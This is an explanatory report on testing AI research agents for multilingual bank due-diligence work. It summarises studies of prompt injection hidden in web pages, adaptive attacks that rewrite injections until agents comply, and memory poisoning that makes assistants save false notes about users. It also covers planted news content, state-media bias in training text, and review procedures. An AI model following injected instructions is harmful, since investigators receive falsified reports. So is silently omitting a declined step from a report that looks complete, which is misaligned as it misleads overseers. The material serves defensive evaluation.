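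Filters can do much better when the request is openly harmful. In the joint agent exercise, the Canadian team ran a small safety classifier called Granite Guardian on Telugu prompts. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the sensitive-information prompts as harmful. The team did not report how many legitimate requests the classifier would block. A compliance department would need to know this, because an analyst might paste in the Kuala Lumpur fraud judgment and ask how the scheme worked.

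Limits on what the agent can open still apply when it fails to recognise a harmful request, whatever the language. If the agent investigating Harbour Lotus has no access to other customers' passports, it cannot disclose them to someone who asks in Malay.

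## Misleading and hostile text in the sources

An honest analyst with a well-behaved agent can still get a false report if the text that the agent reads, or learned from, is misleading. This can happen in three ways:

| | Where the misleading text is | Example from the Harbour Lotus inquiry | What most tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | In a page or document, addressed to AI systems | A web page tells AI systems to leave Hùng out of their reports | Agents reading documents and web pages |
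| Planted content | On the web, addressed to anyone who searches | A paid article describes Lin Meihua as the founder and sole owner | Chatbots answering questions about the news |
| One-sided training text | In the text from which the model learned | The model describes a state-linked shareholder in the words of official newspapers | Models answering from memory |

Models clearly give different answers to political questions in different languages, and they probably repeat more planted claims in Mandarin than in English. The results for hidden instructions conflict.

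### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injections can work because a language model receives the user's question and the documents as one sequence of tokens, in which nothing reliably separates the instructions it should follow from text that should only be read.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) collects injections from websites that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models classified 58,036 of about 1.1 million suspicious pages as containing a real attempt to redirect an agent. The finished benchmark has 38,675 attacked pages, including some from an earlier collection. In 24.4% of these pages, the instruction shared no language with the page, most often because an English instruction appeared on a non-English page. An investigator who sends an agent to Chinese or Vietnamese websites should therefore expect injected instructions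 in English there too.

When copied word for word, these instructions worked on only 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 93% against Gemini 3.1 Pro when other models rewrote the instructions after each failure, for up to 64 attempts.

Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded much more often than attacks that had to make it change something else, such as a file. The success rates were 41% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5. This is a problem for investigators because leaving Hùng out of a report changes only the answer, and restricting what the agent can do would not prevent that.

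In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked to check it separately. A separate check before the agent reads a page could therefore help, but it would also flag some harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at this task, flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages, while two small detectors that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose flagged 1% to 7%.

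All these rates combine results from many languages, so they do not show whether an agent is easier to mislead in Vietnamese than in English. Some new tests do not compare languages at all. For example, the tasks and attacks in *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of hidden instructions for agents, are all in English.

### MAPS: the same attacks with requests in twelve languages

Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, compared agents' security across languages directly. They took 805 tasks from four English benchmarks and translated them into German, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. With the English originals, this gave 9,660 versions. The four benchmarks were:

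- GAIA (165 tasks), which asks questions that take several steps and tools to answer.
- MATH (140), which has difficult school mathematics problems.
- SWE-Bench (100), which involves bugs in real software.
- The Agent Security Benchmark (400), in which an attacker tries to make an agent misuse its tools, for example through injected instructions or false entries in its memory.

The team translated the user's requests but left the tools, documents and code in English, the reverse of the setup in the Harbour Lotus inquiry.

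The table shows the percentage of GAIA tasks solved and the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A higher attack success rate means a less secure agent.

| Language of the request | GAIA tasks solved, GPT-o1 | Successful attacks, GPT-5 mini | Successful attacks, Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.3 | 32.7 | 48.2 |
| Arabic | 31.6 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Chinese | 40.8 | 58.7 | 44.7 |
| German | 35.1 | 40.0 | 65.0 |
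| Hebrew | 35.4 | 40.5 | 57.1 |
| Hindi | 34.0 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Italian | 33.2 | 39.2 | 59.2 |
| Japanese | 36.0 | 56.0 | 48.9 |
| Korean | 34.5 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| Portuguese | 37.4 | 57.0 | 63.8 |
| Russian | 39.1 | 39.5 | 61.5 |
| Spanish | 35.0 | 39.2 | 57.6 |

GPT-o1 solved fewer GAIA tasks in every other language than in English, losing about 12 points on average. Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded more often in every other language than in English, by an average of 14.6 points. MATH and SWE-Bench scores fell by only about a point on average.

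Chinese had the smallest performance loss on GAIA but the largest rise in successful attacks on GPT-5 mini, so a bank cannot assume that an agent that works well in Chinese is also secure in Chinese. With Qwen 2 7B, attacks succeeded slightly less often in Chinese than in English, which Hofman and colleagues attribute to Qwen's strong training in Chinese and Japanese. Both models are old and small, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents, but they show that the same language can make one model more vulnerable and another less.

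### What the MAPS security figures measure

The 26-point difference between English and Chinese for GPT-5 mini is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Portuguese and Spanish are very similar, yet attacks succeeded 57% of the time in Portuguese and 39% in Spanish. A model's ability in the two languages can hardly differ enough to explain that gap, so details of the translations may have had a large effect.

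Native speakers reviewed about a quarter of the translations and judged 94% of those good enough to answer. The published ratings cover ten languages, and only Chinese is missing.

The paper also contradicts itself about whether the team translated the attack text. The team writes in one passage that it left the text unchanged, and in another that translated attacks were enough to get past the agents' safeguards. If the attacks stayed in English, GPT-5 mini was more vulnerable to them when its user wrote in Chinese. If they were in Chinese, the model may have failed to recognise a Chinese attack. A bank would need different protection in each case.

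Translating each request back into English before the agent saw it reduced successful attacks on GPT-5 mini from an average of 47.3% to 40.4%. In Chinese, the rate fell from 58.7% to 35.5%, close to the English rate. Letting the agent decide whether to translate worked almost as well in Chinese (36.0%) but less well on average (43.3%). In Hebrew, however, translation raised the rate from 40.5% to 48.0%.

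### More foreign text, larger losses

Hofman and colleagues also compared the losses with the share of each prompt that was not in English. SWE-Bench prompts consist mostly of code, which stayed the same in every version, and MATH problems contain many formulas. GAIA and security prompts are mostly ordinary language, so more of their text was translated, and their losses were much larger.

Four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in much more than the amount of translated text. A second comparison is more convincing because it keeps the agent the same. When the team gave the GAIA agent the MATH problems, its average loss outside English was only about one point. The larger loss on GAIA must therefore come from something about the tasks, possibly the amount of ordinary language or the kind of reasoning they require.

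Investigations consist almost entirely of ordinary language, so this pattern suggests they would have large losses. Hofman and colleagues expect worse results when the documents are also in another language, but they did not test this. They switched off the GAIA agent's web search, so the losses do not include any difficulty in finding foreign-language evidence.

### False memories from foreign documents

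Some agents keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text hidden in a document could make an assistant save a false note about its user. At a bank, such a note might record that the analyst has already cleared Harbour Lotus. The agent could rely on the note weeks later, when nobody is looking at the document any more.

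Most of the study used English documents, but the team repeated the first stage with 200 documents in 20 other languages, including Chinese and Indonesian but not Malay or Vietnamese. Nearly all were BBC news articles. The attack text stayed in English, so this part of the study tested the most common language mismatch Chen and colleagues found on real websites.

The team also tried four defences. A *plain warning* told the assistant not to follow a document's instructions to save notes. An *optimised warning* was a version of the plain warning that a program had improved through repeated trials. *Marking* put labels around the document to show that it was untrusted and added a strict reminder. The fourth defence combined the plain warning with marking. The table shows how often, in percent, each assistant saved the false note. In the four columns with a defence, the team used an attack it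 had adapted to get past such defences.

| Model | No defence, English documents | No defence, other languages | Plain warning, other languages | Optimised warning, other languages | Marking, other languages | Warning and marking, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 4.0 | 92.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
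| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 96.0 | 55.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 17.0 | 68.5 | 54.0 |

Without a defence, the document's language made almost no difference, except for a small drop with Kimi. The comparison is inexact because the English set also included legal filings, code and other kinds of document. But it gives no reason to think that an English instruction is more or less effective inside a Chinese or Indonesian article.

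The defences also worked about as well as they had with English documents, except when GPT-5.4 had both the warning and the marking. In that case, the adapted attack succeeded 26.4% of the time in English documents and 49.5% of the time in those in other languages. A bank that had tested this defence only in English would have underestimated the risk in other languages by almost half.

A saved false note does harm only if the agent later uses it. In follow-up tests in English, agents with a saved note in their context acted on it in 60% to 89% of tasks on a related subject and in at most 17% of tasks on unrelated subjects.

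The software around the model mattered more than the language of the document. GPT-5.5 saved the false note 97% of the time with instructions and tools modelled on ChatGPT's, and 3% of the time with those modelled on Claude's. These rates come from 100 English samples, but the difference is so large that a bank cannot assume the table's figure for GPT-5.5 applies to its own system.

The study does not show how well these defences would work against an instruction in Vietnamese or Malay, because the attack text was always in English. Such an instruction would also be harder for people to catch. An English-speaking reviewer scrolling through a Vietnamese registry page may notice a stray English sentence, but not an extra Vietnamese one.

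### Planted claims in the news

Planted content can mislead an agent if it looks like evidence and is there when the agent searches. It does not need to give the agent instructions, so filters that look for hidden instructions will miss it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 leading AI tools on ten false claims favourable to China, in Mandarin and English. When the questions were worded as an ordinary user might ask them, the tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the sources and systems the tools rely on in each language.

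That explanation is plausible, but the audit is small. If each tool answered one such question per claim, the difference is about ten answers out of 110. The audit used only ten claims, so one or two that were unusually common on Mandarin websites could account for much of the difference.

An earlier audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern. It tested ten chatbots in seven languages, and failure rates were above 50% in Russian and Chinese. The lowest rate was 34%, in French (NewsGuard, *AI's Multilingual Failure*, 2025). These rates count both repeating a false claim and giving no answer as failures, so they do not show that chatbots became more reliable between 2025 and 2026.

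The same problem affects comparisons between Chinese and Western models. Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims favourable to China 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. For an investigator, a refusal is less dangerous than a false statement because it is visible. It becomes more dangerous if an agent built on such a model declines one step of an inquiry and then writes a report that omits the step but looks complete.

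NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did well, but the AI summaries above search results were less reliable in some products. Results evidently depend heavily on which claims and tools are tested, so neither 33% nor 24% is a general error rate.

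### From news claims to company records

These audits graded chatbots' answers to single questions, and none tested an agent that carries out an investigation. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it on a website, learned it in training, or accepted it because the question implied it. Very recent claims are unlikely to come from training, so their most likely sources are the search results and the question. None of the audits covered Malay or Vietnamese.

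Corporate investigations may be more exposed than these results suggest. An agent that finds a false story about Taiwan can also find thousands of other news reports, some of which correct the story, but it would find almost no other coverage of Harbour Lotus. If Hùng paid a few Vietnamese business websites to describe Lin Meihua as the company's founder, an agent might find nothing else about her in the press.

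Copies make this worse, because an agent can mistake five websites carrying the same press release for five independent sources. Planted stories may also falsely cite a trusted outlet. For example, a NewsGuard test of five Chinese models included the claim that a major Singapore newspaper had cited Reuters on a plan by China to "reclaim" Taiwan in June 2025. An agent should therefore trace a claim to its earliest source and check that the source published it. For Harbour Lotus, the corporate filing should outweigh any number of articles, because a paid article cannot change who the registered shareholders are.

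### State media in training text

Text that a model absorbed during training may also mislead it. Waight, Yang and colleagues studied this in six steps in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which *Nature* published online in May 2026 and in print that July.

They first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models. They compared runs of five words and found that 3.1 million of CulturaX's Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Such text was about 41 times as common as text from Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of the documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched.

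Companies could have filtered these articles out of their training text, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web pages. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the models' training text, though they may have come from other websites that copied them rather than from a state newspaper.

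The team then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on additional state media articles to test whether such text changes a model's answers. After as few as 6,400 articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the additional training and no after it. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

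The experiment shows that state media can have this effect, but it probably exaggerates the effect's size. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that text a model sees last influences it more than text mixed into years of web pages.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state media mainly in Chinese, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when asked in Chinese. To test this, Waight and colleagues had nine people compare pairs of answers to the same question without knowing which language each came from. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The result held for questions from real users, and the difference grew with model size, so a bank should not expect a larger model to remove it.

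In the last step, the team compared 37 countries that each have their own dominant language. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference. The models in the published paper are now retired, but the team repeated the work with newer ones. In the Good Authority article, they report the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. They give Vietnam as an example of a country where the media, and so the training text, contain less criticism of the government.

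The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways, and a model might also adapt its tone to the expected preferences of a language's speakers. The Chinese evidence is stronger because it includes the training text and an experiment, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a commercial model's real training data.

The flyingpenguin blog post *State Media Control Influences LLMs Just Look at George Washington* objects that the same test would find American national myths in English text. The post is a polemic and offers no measurements, but the objection is fair. The study measures how answers differ between languages, not which answer is true, so the English answer may be the one-sided one on some questions.

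### A Chinese source about an official

In all these comparisons, the models answered from memory. An agent summarising a Chinese article works from the text, so the 75.3% figure does not apply to its summaries, though the same training could still affect them.

Suppose a city government in Xiamen owns part of the firm that holds Harbour Lotus, and the agent finds an article about the firm's chairman in a local party newspaper. The article praises his leadership and says he left an earlier post for health reasons. A faithful summary would attribute both statements to the newspaper. If the agent drops the attribution, the analyst reads in English that the chairman is a respected manager who once retired because of illness. Brandon Stewart, who co-wrote the study, told Princeton SPIA (2026) that models "separate the message from the messenger".

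The model's training could add to the problem when the agent has to fill a gap or choose a word. If the article does not explain what the firm does, the agent may add background from memory, and that background may come from official sources. If a Chinese phrase could be either a neutral description or a euphemism, the model may choose the reading that was most common in its training data. For example, an official announcement that someone is under investigation for 严重违纪违法 ("serious violations of discipline and law") usually concerns corruption, but a summary that mentions only a breach of discipline makes it sound like a minor office matter.

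Numbers and names are probably more reliable than descriptions. State media have no obvious influence on how a model reads a shareholding of 60%, but they could well affect whether it calls a transaction a reform or a sale to insiders. An analyst should therefore ask for the outlet's name, its owner and the original wording beside every description of an official or a state-linked company.

Asking in English may help, because English answers were less favourable to the Chinese government. But Chinese text in the prompt could make the answer more favourable, and none of these studies tested an English question about a Chinese document. A direct test would be to give an agent the same facts about an official in a Chinese article and an English one, ask for an English summary of each, and compare what the summaries leave out.

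## Testing an agent and setting rules for human review

Suppose the bank's agent has handled English company inquiries well, and the bank now wants to use it on Chinese, Vietnamese and Malay documents. No published test covers that job, so the bank needs its own. The six steps below are illustrated with the Harbour Lotus inquiry, but a newsroom could follow them too.

### Step 1: List the decisions and the cost of each error

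| Decision | Possible error | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone stand behind Lin Meihua? | The agent misses the footnote | The bank opens an account for a hidden owner, who may be under sanctions |
| Are 阮文雄 and Nguyễn Văn Hùng the same man? | The agent treats them as two people | The same |
| Is he the man convicted in Kuala Lumpur? | The agent merges two people | The bank refuses an innocent customer |
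| Are there any damaging records? | The agent wrongly reports none | Nobody looks again |

These costs determine how reliable an answer must be before the bank accepts it without review. If a wrong answer costs L, a review costs C, and the reviewer would catch the error, the bank should accept the answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − C/L. If a review costs $50 and wrongly refusing a customer costs $1,000, the minimum is 95%. If missing a sanctioned owner costs $100,000, the minimum is 99.95%. The bank would need about 6,000 test items without an error to show that an agent is that reliable, so a person should check every answer that could miss a sanctioned owner.

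The bank should also write down what counts as a pass before it sees any results, because after a disappointing test it could easily decide that a five-point gap is acceptable.

### Step 2: Build the test from documents written in the source language

The test should use documents that people wrote in the source language, such as real filings from Xiamen and judgments from Kuala Lumpur. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also argues for native-language material in its July 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The brief covers weapons and cyber risks, and it describes current practice without measuring how well it works. But its point that translated English tests can miss problems with no English counterpart also applies to banks. A test translated from American filings would probably never use the term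 代持.

A professional translator translates each Chinese document into English, and a second translator checks the translation. The agent then gets the same English question about the original and the translation. Translation errors therefore affect only the English score, and the Chinese documents stay as hard as they are in real work.

The English version can reveal an answer, though. A translator who recognises 阮文雄 as a Vietnamese name and writes "Nguyen Van Hung" has already done the name matching, so names need a separate test. Translated English may also be easier or harder than ordinary English. Testing the agent on a few dozen filings originally written in English would show whether that matters.

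A careless translation can make an agent look far worse than it is. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) revisited the 165 GAIA questions that Hofman and colleagues had machine-translated for MAPS. Linguists corrected the Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese versions, and the team tested three models on the questions before and after the corrections. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the five languages.

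| Model | English | Machine-translated | After repair | Share of the gap that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 41.1 | 62.5 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 52% |

The gains in individual languages ranged from 10.9 points for GPT-5.4 in Portuguese to 32.7 for Claude in Hindi. Translation seems to have hurt performance more here than in OmnilingualGAIA2, where Caciolai and colleagues attributed 35% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to it.

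Some of the errors made a question impossible to get right. The answer to one question was CUB, Cuba's three-letter Olympic code, but the Arabic answer key gave the word for a lion cub. Another question, meant to be in German, was in Italian and included the answer. Hofman's reviewers had judged 94% of a sample of MAPS translations good enough to answer, but Kim's linguists changed 81% to 100% of the questions, depending on the language. Both results can be right, because many changes only improved the style, and a question that reads well can still have a wrong answer key.

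The answer key is the first thing to check. Gemini's result changed after repair in 67.9% of cases where linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, and in 40.6% of cases where they had flagged awkward wording. These figures don't isolate the effect of each repair, because many questions had several problems and some results would have changed on a second run anyway.

Some repairs also changed the task. A question about returning bottles on an American road trip became one about Korean roads and a Korean recycling scheme. Reviewers tried to keep the difficulty the same, but part of the gain may come from easier questions. Kim and colleagues also work for LILT, which sells translation services. But the gains are too large and the broken answer keys too obvious to dismiss. A bank that wants matched items should correct errors but keep the facts of each case unchanged.

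Kim and colleagues ran inexpensive automatic checks before the human review, and a bank could do the same. Ordinary code checked that each text was in the right language and had kept its numbers and web addresses, and that the question did not contain the answer. Model judges then checked one narrow point at a time, such as whether the answer still fitted the question. A linguist reviewed every item, and a second linguist and a machine-learning researcher checked the result.

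The test should also include cases that published benchmarks leave out, such as customers with no damaging records and customers who share a name with a criminal. The bank should keep the test items private and replace some regularly, because answers can leak into training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such leaks are harder to detect in languages other than English, since a model may have been trained on the same item in English.

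### Step 3: Choose the sample size

Because every item exists in two languages, the bank can compare results item by item. Only items that the agent solves in one language and not the other carry information about the gap. If *a* is the share solved only in English and *b* the share solved only in the other language, the number of matched items needed is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

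The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists (80% power). If the agent solves 10% of items only in English and 5% only in Chinese, the gap is five points and the bank needs about 470 items:

| Solved only in English | Solved only in the other language | Gap | Matched items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 155 |
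| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 780 |
| 9% | 6% | 3 points | 1,310 |

If an agent's results vary from run to run, it will by chance solve more items in one language but not the other, so the same five-point gap can take 780 items to detect. Averaging several runs of each item reduces this problem. Without items matched across the languages, a test would need about 1,090 items in each language to tell 80% accuracy from 75%.

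The bank needs 470 items for each language it adds. If an item takes half an hour to write and check, that is 235 hours per language. A smaller team could start with 155 items and look for a ten-point gap, but if it found no significant difference, a gap of several points could still exist. The items should also come from many documents. Ten questions about one filing provide much less evidence than ten questions about ten filings, because misreading one page can make the agent get all ten questions about that filing wrong.

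For rare but serious errors, the error rate itself matters more than its difference from the rate in English. If the agent wrongly merges none of 300 pairs of namesakes, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. With only 60 pairs, it could be as high as 5%.

### Step 4: Check the judge against native speakers

With three new languages and 470 matched items in each, every run of the bank's test produces 2,820 answers. Ordinary code can grade many of them, such as a birth year or a percentage of shares. The bank will probably want a model judge for the rest, and it should check that judge in each language.

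Researchers often skip this check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual work. Eight did not compare the judge with human or reference labels in any language. Another paper built a dialogue judge for five languages, including Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English.

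Older models were poor judges of answers across languages. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) had 12 models choose the better of two answers, and they were right 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In languages with little training text, the models tended to mark good answers down and bad ones up. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models in 25 languages. Agreement between the models' verdicts on different language versions of the same material was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

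Newer models do much better on simple verdicts but not on every task. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) compared GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a cheap decision model. The first three rows show balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

| | GPT-6.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this exam answer right? (23 languages) | 96.1 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
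| Do the passages support this sentence? (5 languages) | 73.5 | 74.1 | 69.0 |
| Does this summary contain invented content? (10 languages) | 79.2 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Same verdict as in English on exam answers | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Cost per 1,000 judgments | $0.82–5.01 | $0.16–1.24 | $0.03–0.08 |

All three models were weakest at deciding whether a source supports a claim, which is what an investigator mostly needs a judge to do. GPT-6.1 ran at low reasoning effort and gave no explanations, so it might do better with more time. But its 97.8% agreement with English on exam answers is not a reason to trust its judgment on the Harbour Lotus footnote.

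The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number, because accepting wrong answers hides a performance gap between languages, while rejecting right ones exaggerates it. In languages with little training text, Jev often accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These cases made up 8.3% of all its verdicts, compared with 1.9% in widely used languages. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of right answers.

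Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time in both English and Malay. The judge accepts 98% of right answers in either language, but it accepts 3% of wrong English answers and 20% of wrong Malay ones. The agent would score 79% in English and 82% in Malay, and the bank would conclude that it works better in Malay.

LLM judges may also prefer machine-translated text to human writing. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on pairs of texts in 30 languages. One text in each pair was written by a person, and the other was the same text after machine translation into another language and back. GPT-4o showed some preference for the machine-translated version across the languages, most strongly in those with little training text. GPT-4o is an old model, but a bank should still watch for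 this bias if its agent writes reports in Malay.

The judge's prompt can also affect its scores. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, translated the judge's instructions into the language of the text. For identical texts, this raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. When Liu and colleagues did the same with Jev, accuracy hardly changed. English instructions are therefore a reasonable default, but the bank should test the exact judge and prompt it will use. Examples in the prompt can matter too. Caciolai and colleagues removed English-only examples from their judge's prompt because these could lead it to reject correct answers in other languages.

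*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) describes a first check that needs no human graders. The tester damages a good answer in a known way, then asks the AI judge which version is better, showing the two in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same verdict in both orders 63% of the time in English and 48% in Swahili. These figures come from one small model and ten source answers per language, so they are only a demonstration. KC also proposes a minimum reliability score of 0.65, but the score depends on weights that KC chose, so the bank shouldn't treat 0.65 as a safety standard.

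The method itself is useful for checking the judge. The bank could take a correct report on Harbour Lotus and change Hùng to Hưng, delete "on behalf of", or attach the convicted man's birth year to the owner. A judge that misses these changes is not fit to grade the test.

If the judge passes, two native speakers of each language should each grade the same 200 answers in that language without seeing the judge's verdicts. The bank can then count how often the judge wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects an answer, and compare how often it disagrees with the speakers to how often they disagree with each other. In the government institutes' tests of agents, one judge disagreed with people on about half of the Mandarin data-leak tasks, which an English-only check would not have revealed.

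### Step 5: Test each part of the work separately

An overall score shows whether there is a gap, but not what to fix. The bank should therefore run separate tests:

| Part | What the agent gets | What to measure in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The question and the full collection or live web | Share of the needed documents found |
| Reading | The question and the right documents | Share of correct answers |
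| Name matching | Records with names in different scripts, including namesakes | Wrong merges and missed matches |
| Confidence | Its own answers to the test questions | Errors among answers above the threshold |
| Manipulation | Pages with planted instructions, and requests it should refuse | Share of attacks that succeed |

Suppose the agent solves 80% of the inquiries in English and 60% in Chinese. If it scores 88% in English and 85% in Chinese when given the right documents, most of the gap comes from search, and the bank should try a better retriever or search queries in Chinese. If it scores 88% and 66%, it has trouble reading Chinese, and better search would help much less.

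For name matching, the bank should test the whole system, not just the model. If blocking never pairs 阮文雄 with Nguyễn Văn Hùng, even a perfect model would miss the match. The Frontier Model Forum also advises testing a model and the finished product separately, because a failure outside English could come from the model or from the filters around it.

The Forum also recommends reporting results by language, and by script where relevant, rather than relying on a single average, and including how much the graders disagreed. Since nobody can test every language thoroughly, it suggests full testing for the most important languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety check for the rest. A bank could choose which languages to test fully based on how many of its customers use each one and how much risk those customers pose.

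Manipulation tests should cover more languages than other tests, because the attacker chooses the language. A bank with no Telugu-speaking customers can still receive a request in Telugu, or one that mixes Malay, English and Chinese characters.

### Step 6: Set the rules for review

In their test of decision models, Du and colleagues found that a threshold set for 95% accuracy accepted 85% of answers in English and an average of 73% in the other languages. The table shows the resulting review workload, assuming 20 minutes per review.

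| Language | Sent for review per 1,000 | Hours of review | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 150 | 50 | 850 | 43 |
| Average of 13 others | 270 | 90 | 730 | 37 |
| Malay | 208 | 69 | 792 | 40 |
| Vietnamese | 257 | 86 | 743 | 37 |
| Chinese | 280 | 93 | 720 | 36 |

To reach the same accuracy, the bank would need 80% more review time in other languages than in English, and the reviewers would have to read the language. These figures come from short questions with fixed options, so long investigations may well need more review time.

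Stricter limits on errors leave many more cases for human review. When Jev checked exam answers for Liu and colleagues, accepting only verdicts with at least 70% confidence left 5.1% of the accepted verdicts wrong and 183 of every 1,000 answers for review. A 90% threshold cut the error rate to 1.5% but left 530 per 1,000 for review. At 95%, the error rate was 0.8%, with 720 per 1,000 left for review.

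Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model is cheaper than hiring reviewers, but it doesn't always help. When the team sent the least confident tenth of Jev's verdicts to GPT-6.1, accuracy on exam answers rose from 89.6% to 92.7%. On two tasks that involved judging text quality, the gain was under one point.

### Four ways to reduce errors

A bank can also try to stop errors before they reach a reviewer. It can translate every document into English, search in both languages, run the agent several times and have native speakers review its work. Each of these measures addresses a different problem.

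| Measure | What it helps with | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full machine translation | English-speaking staff can read everything | Hides mistranslations | One model call or more per document |
| Searching in both languages | Documents that English queries miss | Depends on the right names and terms | About twice as many searches |
| Three runs | Errors that vary between runs | Misses errors that repeat | Three times the model cost |
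| Native-speaker review | Misread passages and wrong names | Reviewers are scarce and can miss errors | The most staff time |

*Machine translation* helps only if the agent reads English better than the source language. In the XBCP tests, GPT-OSS-120B read English better than Chinese, while Qwen3.6-35B read them almost equally well. Translation after the search cannot recover a document that the agent never found, and nobody can translate the whole web in advance. If the translation turns 代持 (holding an asset on someone else's behalf) into "holds", a reviewer who reads only English cannot notice the error. Machine translation is therefore best used as a reading aid beside the original.

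*Searching in both languages* probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because search caused most of the losses for the strongest reader in XBCP. The evidence that it works is still indirect, so the bank should measure the effect in its own search test.

*Repeated runs* did not make up for the performance lost outside English for most of the seven agents that Caciolai and colleagues tested, because the same tasks failed every time. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 26% of tasks in the other languages on all three attempts and solved only 40% on all three. If the failed attempts at each task all gave the same wrong answer, about two out of five unanimous results would be wrong. The true share would be lower, because failed attempts would sometimes give different answers.

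*Native-speaker review* is the only one of the four in which someone who knows the language reads the original text. Kim and colleagues warn that reviewers can miss errors because they tend to assume well-written text is correct, so the team trained each linguist individually and required them to tick a box for every type of error. The Frontier Model Forum asks for both native fluency and expertise in the subject, which for a bank means someone who knows how Chinese companies record nominee shareholders.

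The bank should search in both languages as a matter of routine and use repeated runs to find extra cases for review. A native speaker with the right expertise should always check some findings, whatever the agent's confidence:

- a match between names in different scripts, if the conclusion depends on it
- a claim that someone committed a crime
- a finding that someone does or does not control a company through another person
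- a report of no records for a high-risk customer

The reviewers should also check a random 5% of the answers that the bank accepts automatically, or about 37 of 730. Otherwise, the bank would not learn about errors that the agent makes with high confidence.

### What every finding should contain

Every finding should include the name in its original script and the passage that supports it. For Harbour Lotus, the entry might look like this:

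| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Lin Meihua holds her shares for another person |
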